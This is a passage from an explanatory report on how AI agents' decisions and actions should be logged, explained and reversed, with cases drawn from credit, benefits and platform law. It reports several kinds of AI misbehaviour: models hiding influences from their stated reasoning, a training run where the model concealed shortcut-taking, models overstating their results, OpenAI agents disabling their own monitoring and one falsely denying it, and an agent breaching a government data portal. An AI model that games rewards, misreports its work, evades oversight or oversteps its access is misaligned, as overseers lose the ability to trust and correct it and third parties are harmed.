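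Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another AI model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. These are the results for the five hints that consisted of added text:

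| Hint | Times it changed the answer | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

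The average was 69.7 percent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Size made little difference.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, nearly double its result in Anthropic's. Young suggests the scores differ because the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed and the judge applied a broader standard. When Young scored the same cases with a method that checked keywords first, the average rose to 82.6 percent. These rates depend on the test, so a bank can't use them to estimate how often its own agent would omit a reason. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before. Even the best rate, about 90 percent, would be poor for refusal letters. If that rate held for a bank that refused 1,000 people, about 100 letters would leave out something that had changed the outcome.

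The lowest rate in the table is especially concerning for agents that keep notes between tasks. If Ana's file contained a note that the agent had refused her in January, the agent might refuse her again because of that note but cite only her income as the reason.

A notice also resembles a model's final answer more than its private reasoning. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 percent of 10,506 cases, only in the answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, followed hints 819 times without mentioning one in its answer.

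Those omissions are weaker evidence against the models than they seem, because the models were told to select one answer and weren't asked what had influenced them. The keyword lists also included ordinary words such as "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons. A bank would ask for reasons explicitly and would probably get more of them. But it should still compare the answer with the written reasoning, which it can't do if the provider withholds that reasoning.

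### What an agent reads through its tools

Ben types a sentence or two, and his agent gets nearly everything else from websites, emails and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether models are less open about influences from such sources than about influences from the user's message. They asked 15 models for opinions on issues such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each model also received material, such as emails or browsing history, that revealed the user's political or ethical leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

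The researchers measured how often an answer followed the user's leanings although the reasoning never recorded a decision to do so. The calculation is

silent share = F × (1 − R)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and R is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records 60 percent of those decisions, the silent share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent of all cases.

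The silent share was higher for tool results in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. It was also usually higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails than when a summary stated it.

Gema and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by telling the models to attribute each relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap between the models' openness about tool results and about user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about what users had told them. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference.

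These experiments concern flattery more than fact-finding, and a model may treat a news report differently from a user's politics. But the page about layoffs at Ana's employer also reached the bank's agent through a tool. The bank can't assume that instructing the agent to "state all your reasons" will ensure that the letter mentions that page.

The bank could test the agent's behaviour instead of asking it for reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a method for finding factors that sway a model's decisions but are missing from its reasoning. In one test, the model acts as a loan officer reviewing 2,500 synthetic applications. The method varies a feature of the applications, checks statistically whether approvals change, and discards any factor that the model's reasoning mentions. A bank could run this test before sending any letters. The results would show what tends to influence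 the agent across many applications, but they wouldn't establish why it refused Ana.

### Pressure on the wording

Training models to write better explanations may not fix these problems. Google discovered by accident that such training can go wrong.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), of a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. The run wasn't part of any production model. During training, words connected with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

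If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were about 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Those taken silently rose from 11 to about 46, while those taken openly fell only from 89 to about 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

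Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when breaking a rule increases reward even after the expected penalties, training can favour violations that the monitor misses.

Training a model on its explanations can change the explanations without changing the criteria it uses to decide, which weakens the deterrent effect that the Senate committee of 1976 expected from notices. Suppose Ana's bank rewarded its agent for refusal letters that drew few complaints. The agent could earn the reward by making better decisions, but it could also learn to write "income insufficient" whenever the real reason would draw a complaint. The bank should therefore never train the agent on how recipients react to its letters. Similarly, a regulator should penalise a company when its letter doesn't match the evidence, but should not punish it more harshly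 for disclosing an awkward reason.

Changes in how models reason may also make their written reasoning less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps. Reasoning done that way would leave less text to check.

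### Overstated results and a false denial

Agents also misreport what they did. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

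The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The two reports show that capable models can give false accounts of their own work, including work that affects safety, but neither shows how often an agent gets an ordinary errand wrong and reports it as a success. In both cases someone could compare the account with other evidence, which Ben usually can't do unless he phones the subscription company himself.

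Asking the agent how sure it is won't help much. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with whether the answer was right and with whether the model later chose to commit to it or abstain. In 14 of 16 comparisons involving reasoning models, confidence was more closely related to that choice than to correctness. An agent that has decided to report a cancellation as complete may well report high confidence too.

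### Writing the notice from an action log

Alternatively, ordinary software could write the notice from the action log, so the agent would do the work but not describe it. A useful log needs at least the fields below, shown with invented entries for Ben's printer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and step | Tuesday, 10:42, step 31 |
| Model and instructions in force | Model version, and a saved copy of the provider's and Ben's instructions |
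| Task and limits | Buy a printer for no more than $150 |
| Authority used | Ben's shop login and his card ending 4417 |
| Material received | Saved copy of the product page |
| Exact command | Order one printer for $180 |
| Reply from the other system | Accepted, order 20815 |
| State before and after | No order before, one open order after |
| People affected | Ben |
| Approval | None requested |
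| How to undo it | Free cancellation until Wednesday, 18:00 |

Nannini and colleagues regard compiling an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons as the provider's most basic compliance task. The log records similar information for a single act. "People affected" is the hardest field to fill automatically, because software can detect that the agent changed a database entry without identifying whose entry it is.

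The reply and the resulting state need separate fields because a website can accept a command and then fail to carry it out. The software should check the state again after the agent has finished. For the subscription, it would open the account page and confirm that the status reads "cancelled".

The agent must also be unable to edit the log or turn it off, as OpenAI's two cases show. The provider can store the log under a login that the agent doesn't have. It can also add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that if an entry is later changed, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Neither measure helps if the log isn't detailed enough. If a setup script deleted a folder, for example, the entry "ran setup script" would be accurate but would leave out the deletion.

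Ben's notice for the day might look like this:

A sample notice of an AI assistant's actions on Tuesday first lists three items for the user to check. The assistant bought a printer for $180, above the user's $150 limit (order 20815, card ending 4417), and the user can cancel free of charge until 18:00 on Wednesday. At 11:05 it sent the user's landlord an email the user had not reviewed, promising that the user would be at home on Thursday from 9:00 to 12:00. The user can open the email to send a correction. A refund request failed at 11:31 because the subscription company's website returned an error, and the assistant did not try again. The notice then lists one completed action, a music subscription cancelled at 11:29 and confirmed by the account page at 11:35. Access ends on the 30th, and the user can restart at the same price before then. The notice gives the assistant's explanation for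 this cancellation, "You had not used the service since January," and labels it "not verified."

The software can take almost all of this from the log. It can detect the $30 excess by comparing two fields. The promise to the landlord is the exception, because no field in an email system marks a sentence as a commitment. A language model would have to find such sentences, and the notice should link to the email in case the model misses or misreads one.

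### What the log leaves out

The log can't establish why the agent cancelled the subscription. It might show that the agent searched Ben's inbox for receipts, found no sign of recent use and opened a bank statement, but any or none of these could have led to the cancellation. Saving the agent's written reasoning in the log doesn't solve the problem, because that text has the weaknesses measured by Young and by Gema and colleagues. It would at least preserve what the agent wrote before it acted, so nobody could later replace it with a better reason, much as *Chenery* stops agencies from replacing theirs.

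The sample notice therefore labels the explanation as unverified. Ben can check it because he knows whether he has played any music since January. If he has, he knows the agent relied on a wrong fact and can restart the subscription. Ana is less able to check her explanation because she can't see what the bank's agent read. Labeling the reason "unverified" wouldn't satisfy Regulation B either, so the bank would have to confirm the reason by testing the decision or let a scorecard decide.

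For many notices, a reliable account of the action is enough. Ben can cancel the printer without knowing why the agent exceeded his limit. Chloe mostly needs to know that two entries became one and which details changed. Reasons matter more when someone wants to contest a judgment, as Ana does, or to find out whether a company discriminated.

### How long companies must keep records

Several laws require records that could support such notices, but each was written for a narrower purpose.

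| Law | Who keeps records | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Lenders | Applications, the information used to evaluate them, and the notices | 25 months after the notice for consumer credit |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Records that show compliance | Three years |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatically generated logs under their control | Six months |

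If the bank's agent relied on the page about layoffs, that page was arguably information used to evaluate Ana's application, so Regulation B would require the bank to keep a copy. A link wouldn't be enough, because the page might change or disappear. But the required retention period is shorter than the five years an applicant generally has to sue under ECOA, so the bank may lawfully delete the copy well before Ana's deadline to sue.

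Colorado's three-year record-keeping requirement begins to apply in January 2027. Companies must keep records showing that they complied, but it seems they could keep only proof that they sent notices on time, without a log of what their agents did. Companies that want to rebut the state's proposed presumption of material influence will have a reason to keep more.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an action log. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. EU legislators agreed to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European standards on logging were still drafts when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't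 currently meet the Act's essential requirements, which is a good reason to log the model version at every step.

Under the EU AI Act, an agent that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness is high-risk, so Ana would benefit from the logging rules if she lived in Europe. An agent that handles parcels or runs errands usually isn't high-risk, so Article 12 would not require the delivery company to record the merge of Chloe's entry or Ben's provider to record the printer order. In the United States, Senator Warner's draft bill would fill this gap for Ben.

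Even if the rule did apply, six months may also be too short for Chloe, who might not hear of the merge for a year. But storing the log for longer means keeping copies of Ben's emails, his landlord's replies and strangers' payment histories, and the GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. A provider could keep the commands, replies and changes for several years and delete the copied emails after a few months. For the merge, it would also have to keep Chloe's original entry, because without it nobody could separate her records from the stranger's.

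## What people can do with a notice, and whether they do it

A bank refuses Ana a car loan. Its letter gives the main reason as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and names the credit bureau that supplied the report. Ana has never missed a payment, so she has to find the wrong entry, get the bureau to remove it and persuade the bank to reconsider. US law helps her with the first two steps but hardly at all with the third.

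### From the letter to a corrected file

Under the U.S. Code, the bureau must give Ana a free copy of her file if she asks within 60 days of receiving the letter. If she then disputes the late payment, the Code gives the bureau 30 days to investigate, at no charge to her, and either record the entry's current status or delete it. The bureau can take up to 15 more days if she sends relevant information during the investigation, so she should enclose all her evidence at the start. She should also order her file through the letter, because the bureau would have 45 days from the outset if she used her free annual report instead.

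The bureau asks the company that reported the late payment whether the entry is right. If nobody can verify the entry, the bureau must delete it. If the company confirms it, the entry usually stays, and Ana can add a short statement of her side to the file.

Suppose Ana takes ten days to get the file and spot the entry. She might have a corrected file on day 40, or on day 55 if the bureau uses the extension. She would then have to apply for the loan again, and someone else may already have bought the car.

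The procedure also covers only the bureau's file. If the bank's agent misread Ana's account statement, the bureau has nothing to correct. A bank that wants her business would probably fix the mistake if she phoned, but neither ECOA nor the FCRA requires it to.

### Getting a person to look again

Some other laws come closer to giving people a second decision.

| Procedure | What the person can demand | Must someone reconsider? | Who can enforce it |
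|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA dispute | An investigation of the bureau's file | No | The person and public authorities |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | Yes | The person and data protection authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and of the decision's main elements | No | Regulators |
| Colorado | Correction of wrong facts, and human review | Yes, "to the extent commercially reasonable" | The attorney general |
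| Administrative hearing | A hearing before an impartial official | Yes | The person, by going to court |

A company normally has a month to respond to a request under Article 22(3). The article sets no standard for the human intervention, so courts have had to decide when a person's involvement is real. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. An employee who confirmed Ana's refusal after reading only the agent's summary of her file would contribute about as little.

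Colorado's statute defines review much more precisely. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. The company has to meet this demanding standard only where review is "commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define.

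A regulator should judge whether reviews are a reasonable demand on an employer by the number of people who actually ask for one. The employer that rejected 850 of its 1,000 applicants could argue that reviewing them all would be unreasonable, since at 20 minutes each the reviews would take about 283 hours. But if 3 percent of the rejected applicants asked, the employer would need to do 26 reviews, which would take about nine hours.

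Colorado also lets people correct personal data that is "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate", but not opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. On the scorecard described earlier, Ana could correct a wrongly recorded late payment that cost her points, but not the resulting score of 180. This distinction makes sense for a scorecard because the bank can recalculate the score once the fact is corrected, and rejected applicants would otherwise demand better scores.

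An agent's notes are harder to divide into facts and predictions. Ana can correct "monthly income $1,900" because it is a fact, but not "income likely to fall," which is a prediction. "Unreliable employment history" could be either. A company could keep people from correcting much of its agent's reasoning by having the agent record conclusions instead of the facts behind them. Ana could then challenge that reasoning only through human review.

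Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on an AI system's output, including those made by a human. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere. A comment published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. Article 86 probably adds most where an employee makes the final decision and relies on the software too little for the GDPR's Article 22 to apply.

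It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. Formally, it has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the rules classifying uses such as hiring and credit as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2, 2027. A company could argue that nobody can use the right until then, and the law's wording supports that argument.

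The regulation also largely exempts high-risk systems on the market before that date, unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer that keeps an old hiring tool unchanged might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86. An agent would probably lose the exemption sooner if regulators count a new underlying model as a significant change.

A hearing like the one *Goldberg* required gives people the most, because the official must decide on the evidence presented and can order payments to continue. Few legislators would make a bank pay for one after every refused car loan, but a government agency that stops someone's income has a much weaker case for avoiding that expense.

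### Who can sue over a missing notice

If a lender sends no adverse action notice or gives false reasons, the applicant can sue under ECOA. She can recover her actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her legal costs.

Most courts don't allow a private suit over a missing FCRA notice. Edo could sue GEICO because his case began before the 2003 amendment took effect. That amendment added the duty to notify borrowers who get worse terms, and it exempted violations of "this section" from the Act's rules on private damages. Consumers argued that Congress meant to exempt only the new duty, but in *Perry v. First National Bank* (2006), the federal appeals court in Chicago read "this section" to mean the whole section, including the older duty to give notice of adverse action. A federal judge in Virginia had accepted the consumers' reading that same year, but most courts have followed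 *Perry*.

If an insurer raises a customer's premium because of her credit report and never tells her, only public authorities can penalise it under the FCRA. According to the U.S. Code, the insurer isn't liable if it proves that it kept reasonable procedures to comply. Private suits remain possible over some related duties in other sections of the Act. For example, people can sue a bureau that investigates a dispute carelessly, and job applicants have sued employers that didn't send the advance copy of a report.

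Missing notices are also unusually hard to detect, because the people who should have received them often don't know they were owed one. An authority that waits for complaints will hear mostly about bad notices. To find missing ones, it has to compare a company's refusals with the notices the company sent.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the notice, correction and review duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that seems curable, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the state's Department of Law would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Because individuals can't sue, small companies avoid litigation over technical mistakes, but a company that sends no notices runs little risk until the attorney general finds it.

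EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that individuals can't sue companies for violating these rights. Individuals can still sue under existing discrimination law. In those cases, the statute divides fault between developer and deployer and generally voids contract terms that would protect either from paying for its own discrimination.

### Errors in credit files, and the people who dispute them

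The best evidence on whether checking a credit file is worthwhile comes from the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study. The FTC recruited a nationally representative sample of people with credit histories, who examined their reports from the three national bureaus. The researchers encouraged anyone who found a potentially important error to dispute it. They then obtained new reports and treated an error as confirmed if the bureau had changed the entry.

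Of the 1,001 participants, 262 (26 percent) filed a dispute, according to FTC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. About 20 percent of all participants got at least one report changed, so roughly three in four of those who filed a dispute had some success. The change altered a credit score for 13 percent of participants. For 5 percent, the error was large enough that it might have affected whether they got credit or on what terms.

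Changes to disputed entries are an imperfect measure of error. A bureau may delete an accurate entry that nobody verifies, or keep a wrong one because the lender insists it is correct. In a follow-up, the FTC found that most people with an unresolved dispute still believed their report was wrong, though some may have been mistaken.

Harmful errors should be more common among people refused credit than in the population as a whole. Suppose 5 percent of applicants have a harmful error, and lenders refuse 40 percent of them but only 20 percent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, lenders would refuse 20 with errors and 190 without, so almost one refusal letter in ten would go to someone with a harmful error. The refusal rates are invented, but the point holds whenever errors make refusal more likely.

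Far fewer people normally dispute their files than did in the study. A 2012 CFPB paper put the share at 1.3 to 3.9 percent of consumers, according to the industry's press release, *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate* (PR Newswire). The release presents the low share as evidence of accuracy. The FTC study suggests instead that many people don't check their reports, since 26 percent of participants filed disputes after someone showed them their reports and encouraged them to check. Neither figure is specific to people who have just received a refusal letter.

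Health insurance data give a more direct count of what people do after a refusal. The research organisation KFF found that private insurers in the US Medicare programme denied about 3.4 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2022. Patients or their doctors appealed about 10 percent of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed more than 80 percent of the denials that were appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so wrong denials were probably less common among the other 90 percent, but they would have to be far rarer for the low appeal rate to be harmless.

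### What happens to a dispute

Many people who dispute a credit report don't get a satisfactory answer. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) covers the 18 months to June 2025. About 52 percent of the complaints the CFPB sent to the three bureaus came from people who said they had already tried to fix an error with the bureau. The CFPB also found that the bureaus often sent many people identical or nearly identical replies, some of them more than 1,000 times. In the latest months, each bureau took more than 50 days on average to respond.

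The bureaus' records of earlier disputes differ more than is plausible. About 90 percent of complainants said they had already disputed the problem. From 2024 to mid-2025, Experian confirmed an earlier dispute for roughly that share, Equifax for about 37 percent, and TransUnion for about 30 percent.

The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 (CFPB, 2026). Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026) reports that this was more than twice the 2024 total, and that 88 percent of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting.

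ProPublica (2026) links the bureaus' treatment of these complaints to weaker enforcement. Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of them in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1 percent in 2025, after the CFPB froze investigations and dropped cases. TransUnion's rate roughly halved between the summer of 2025 and October. Equifax had agreed to a legally binding order on its dispute process just before the change of government, and its rate didn't fall similarly. Three companies are a small sample, but the difference is what one would expect if bureaus investigate more carefully under supervision.

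The CFPB gives a different account. It attributes the growth in complaints partly to credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones. It also says that the bureaus had been classifying their responses differently. Together, it reports, they resolved 2.1 million complaints with some non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Both accounts can be true, because a large rise in relief at Equifax could outweigh a collapse at Experian in the combined total. The CFPB's explanation fits the growth in complaints better than it fits the sudden differences between the bureaus.

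Staffing is also a problem. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers in 2021 to respond to disputes over 38 million entries. If they had handled every entry by hand, each worker would have had about 222,000 that year, or roughly one every 30 seconds of working time. TransUnion says it has added staff since.

ProPublica interviewed Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant. Her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan appeared on her credit reports and cut her score by about 85 points. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. Her next dispute included a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it didn't believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

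The CFPB lists AI tools that act for individuals among the causes of the rising volume. Ben's agent could gather his evidence and write a better dispute in a minute than most people could in an evening. But companies can use the same tools to challenge thousands of accurate entries, and bureaus respond with filters that also reject disputes from people like Sheppard. Ben's agent would need to provide reliable proof that he had authorised the dispute.

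### Michigan and Idaho

In two American benefit programmes, people received notices but could do little with them.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud and decide many of the cases. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. If an employer gave only a total for three months, the software could spread the money evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned wages in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February would then seem to have hidden income.

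The system sent suspects a questionnaire, often through their account on the agency's website, and gave them ten days to answer. Many had stopped collecting benefits long before and no longer checked the account. If they didn't reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected both from wages and tax refunds.

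MiDAS issued findings against about 40,000 people without any human involvement. The state later reviewed those findings and concluded that about 85 percent were wrong. Employees had some part in about 22,600 other cases, and about 44 percent of those findings were also wrong. The error rate was much lower in cases with human involvement, but still unacceptably high. In 2022 Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

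Formally, these people had notice, time to reply and a right to appeal. The agency treated their silence as evidence against them, although a dormant account was a much more likely explanation. The questionnaire didn't give the facts behind the accusation, so even innocent people who read it had little to rebut. An AI agent that sends a warning before it acts could easily make the same mistake, so it should not treat silence as agreement unless it has good evidence that the person saw the warning.

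Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. In 2011 many budgets fell sharply, and the state's letters to participants didn't adequately explain why. When participants asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. Participants represented by the American Civil Liberties Union sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

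In 2015, the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld an order protecting the participants' budgets, because the notices probably violated due process. In 2016, after experts had examined the formula, the trial court held that the formula was also too unreliable to satisfy due process. The state had built it on flawed data and discarded many of its own records.

Individual appeals could hardly have revealed that flaw, because each family saw only its own budget. The class action gave the participants access to the formula and the money to hire experts. A single notice can still start such a case if it states that a formula produced the figure and includes enough detail for people to see that something is wrong.

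### Billions of statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act probably produces more automated notices than any other law. A platform must usually send the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post, makes the post harder to find, stops it from earning money, or suspends an account. The statement must give the facts and the legal or contractual ground for the decision, disclose any use of automation, and list the ways to appeal. Except on the smallest platforms, users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint by software alone. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

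Platforms must also send copies to a public database, which opened in September 2023 and has since received tens of billions of them. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found that a notable share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies.

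*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal et al., 2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and found that platforms overwhelmingly cited their own terms of service instead of a law. A user learns little more from "breach of our terms" than from "you failed our internal standards", which US lenders are not allowed to give as a reason. The database also omits the posts, so researchers can count the stated reasons but can't check whether they were right.

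The database is still useful for oversight. An authority can see that one platform uses automation far more than another, or that a type of restriction has suddenly doubled. A similar register of agents' actions could show that one company's agent keeps merging customers' records, even if no customer complains. The register would also need to include reversals, because a high reversal rate is a sign of bad decisions and can't be worked out from a count of notices alone.

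### Whether mandatory disclosure works

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the best-known case against disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that a disclosure helps people make better decisions only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it properly, and recipients read it, understand it and act on it. All three jobs are difficult, and most recipients don't do theirs, often because they reasonably put other things first. Each new notice also leaves them less attention for the others.

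Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep adding disclosures because they cost the government little and offend almost nobody. They also think disclosures do harm, because they can replace rules that would protect people better and because they benefit educated people most.

The evidence suggests that people rarely read general notices. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 households and found that only one or two of every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested privacy notices written to the best current standards and found that they hardly changed what people understood or did.

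People respond more often to letters about their own money. Bhargava and Manoli (2015, *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*) worked with the US tax authority to send different letters to 35,050 people who had failed to claim a tax credit despite an earlier reminder. About 14 percent claimed after a complex letter, 23 percent after a simpler one, and 31 percent when the simpler letter also showed a large possible payment.

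An adverse action notice resembles those tax letters more than a licence agreement. It concerns one person, arrives when she has just lost something she wanted, and tells her whom to contact. The comparison is an inference, because few researchers have tested refusal letters directly. A letter that promises money is also surely more attractive than one that offers a dispute procedure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is much stronger against the advance notices in California and Colorado, which warn people about software before anything has gone wrong.

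Defenders of disclosure also argue that it improves the sender's behaviour even if few recipients read it. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything*, point out that food companies changed their recipes when they had to label trans fats. O'Shaughnessy reports a comparable effect in lending, where the duty to explain refusals makes lenders more cautious about algorithms, may lead them to prefer interpretable models, and has created a market for software that produces the required reasons.

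Evidence that such changes make people better off is weaker. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner after the county made them display hygiene grades, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. In 2019, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the data and found that an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region explained the apparent fall. No comparable study seems to have measured whether the duty to give reasons reduced discrimination in credit.

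Sending notices doesn't by itself make the sender more careful. Michigan's agency sent thousands of them while most of its findings were wrong, because it didn't have to state facts that someone could disprove and few people replied. A notice makes its sender more careful only if it contains a claim specific enough to be false and someone can penalise the sender if it is. Regulation B formally meets the first condition and, for lenders, largely meets the second. Many platforms' statements of reasons fail the first, and Colorado's law only weakly meets the second.

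### Undoing what an agent did

The right to correct data would do little for many of the people agents affect. Ben agrees that his agent ordered a printer for $180, but he wants it to cancel the order. Chloe needs the database operator to separate her record from the stranger's, and the landlord needs to know that Ben won't be at home on Thursday. A notice of an agent's action should therefore offer to reverse the action where possible.

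When reversal is cheap and harms nobody else, the provider should also reverse the act as soon as the user asks and investigate later. A credit bureau investigates before changing a file, and that can take 45 days. If Ben's agent booked the wrong hotel, free cancellation would end long before then. Ben shouldn't have to prove that $150 was a firm limit before his agent cancels the printer.

The provider needs evidence before making a reversal that affects someone else. Suppose the stranger who shares Chloe's record asks the database operator to remove some unpaid bills, saying they are Chloe's, when they might be his. Credit repair companies already use a free procedure to challenge accurate entries, and people would do the same with an undo button. The operator could immediately mark the bills as disputed, so that nobody relies on them, and restore both records from the copies made before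 the merge.

Separating the records doesn't undo decisions that other companies have already made. If a shop refused Chloe a store card because of the stranger's bills, it may never hear of the correction. When a credit bureau deletes an entry, existing law lets the consumer have it notify employers who received the report in the past two years and other recipients from the past six months. Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires an organisation to pass a correction on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A good action log would supply the list of recipients. Neither rule requires the shop to reconsider its decision, so the law would still need to add that requirement.

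Nobody can unsend the email to the landlord, but a correction would help if it arrived before Thursday. If the plumber has already come and charged for a wasted visit, the landlord needs someone to pay the bill, and a right to dispute the email's accuracy would not help him.

For Ana, reversal means a new decision on the same application. If the bank finds that its agent misread her account statement, it should reconsider the loan and offer her the interest rate she would have had on the original date. An employee should read the statement first, because the agent may repeat its mistake.

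## Acts that the agent's operator does not know about

Ana, Ben and Chloe can use a remedy only if somebody knows what an agent did. Ana's bank set up its agent to decide on loans, so the bank expects a decision, and Regulation B's 30-day deadline need not depend on when the bank learns of it. The delivery company didn't expect Chloe's record to be merged and may discover the merge weeks later or never.

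In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic did things to two public bodies without anyone asking them to. The two companies, as the agents' operators, found out roughly two months later.

### Medicare and the Philadelphia police

In the early hours of June 19, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then breached a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

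Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts, released by the government in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed an address where the public can report security problems. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, in a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

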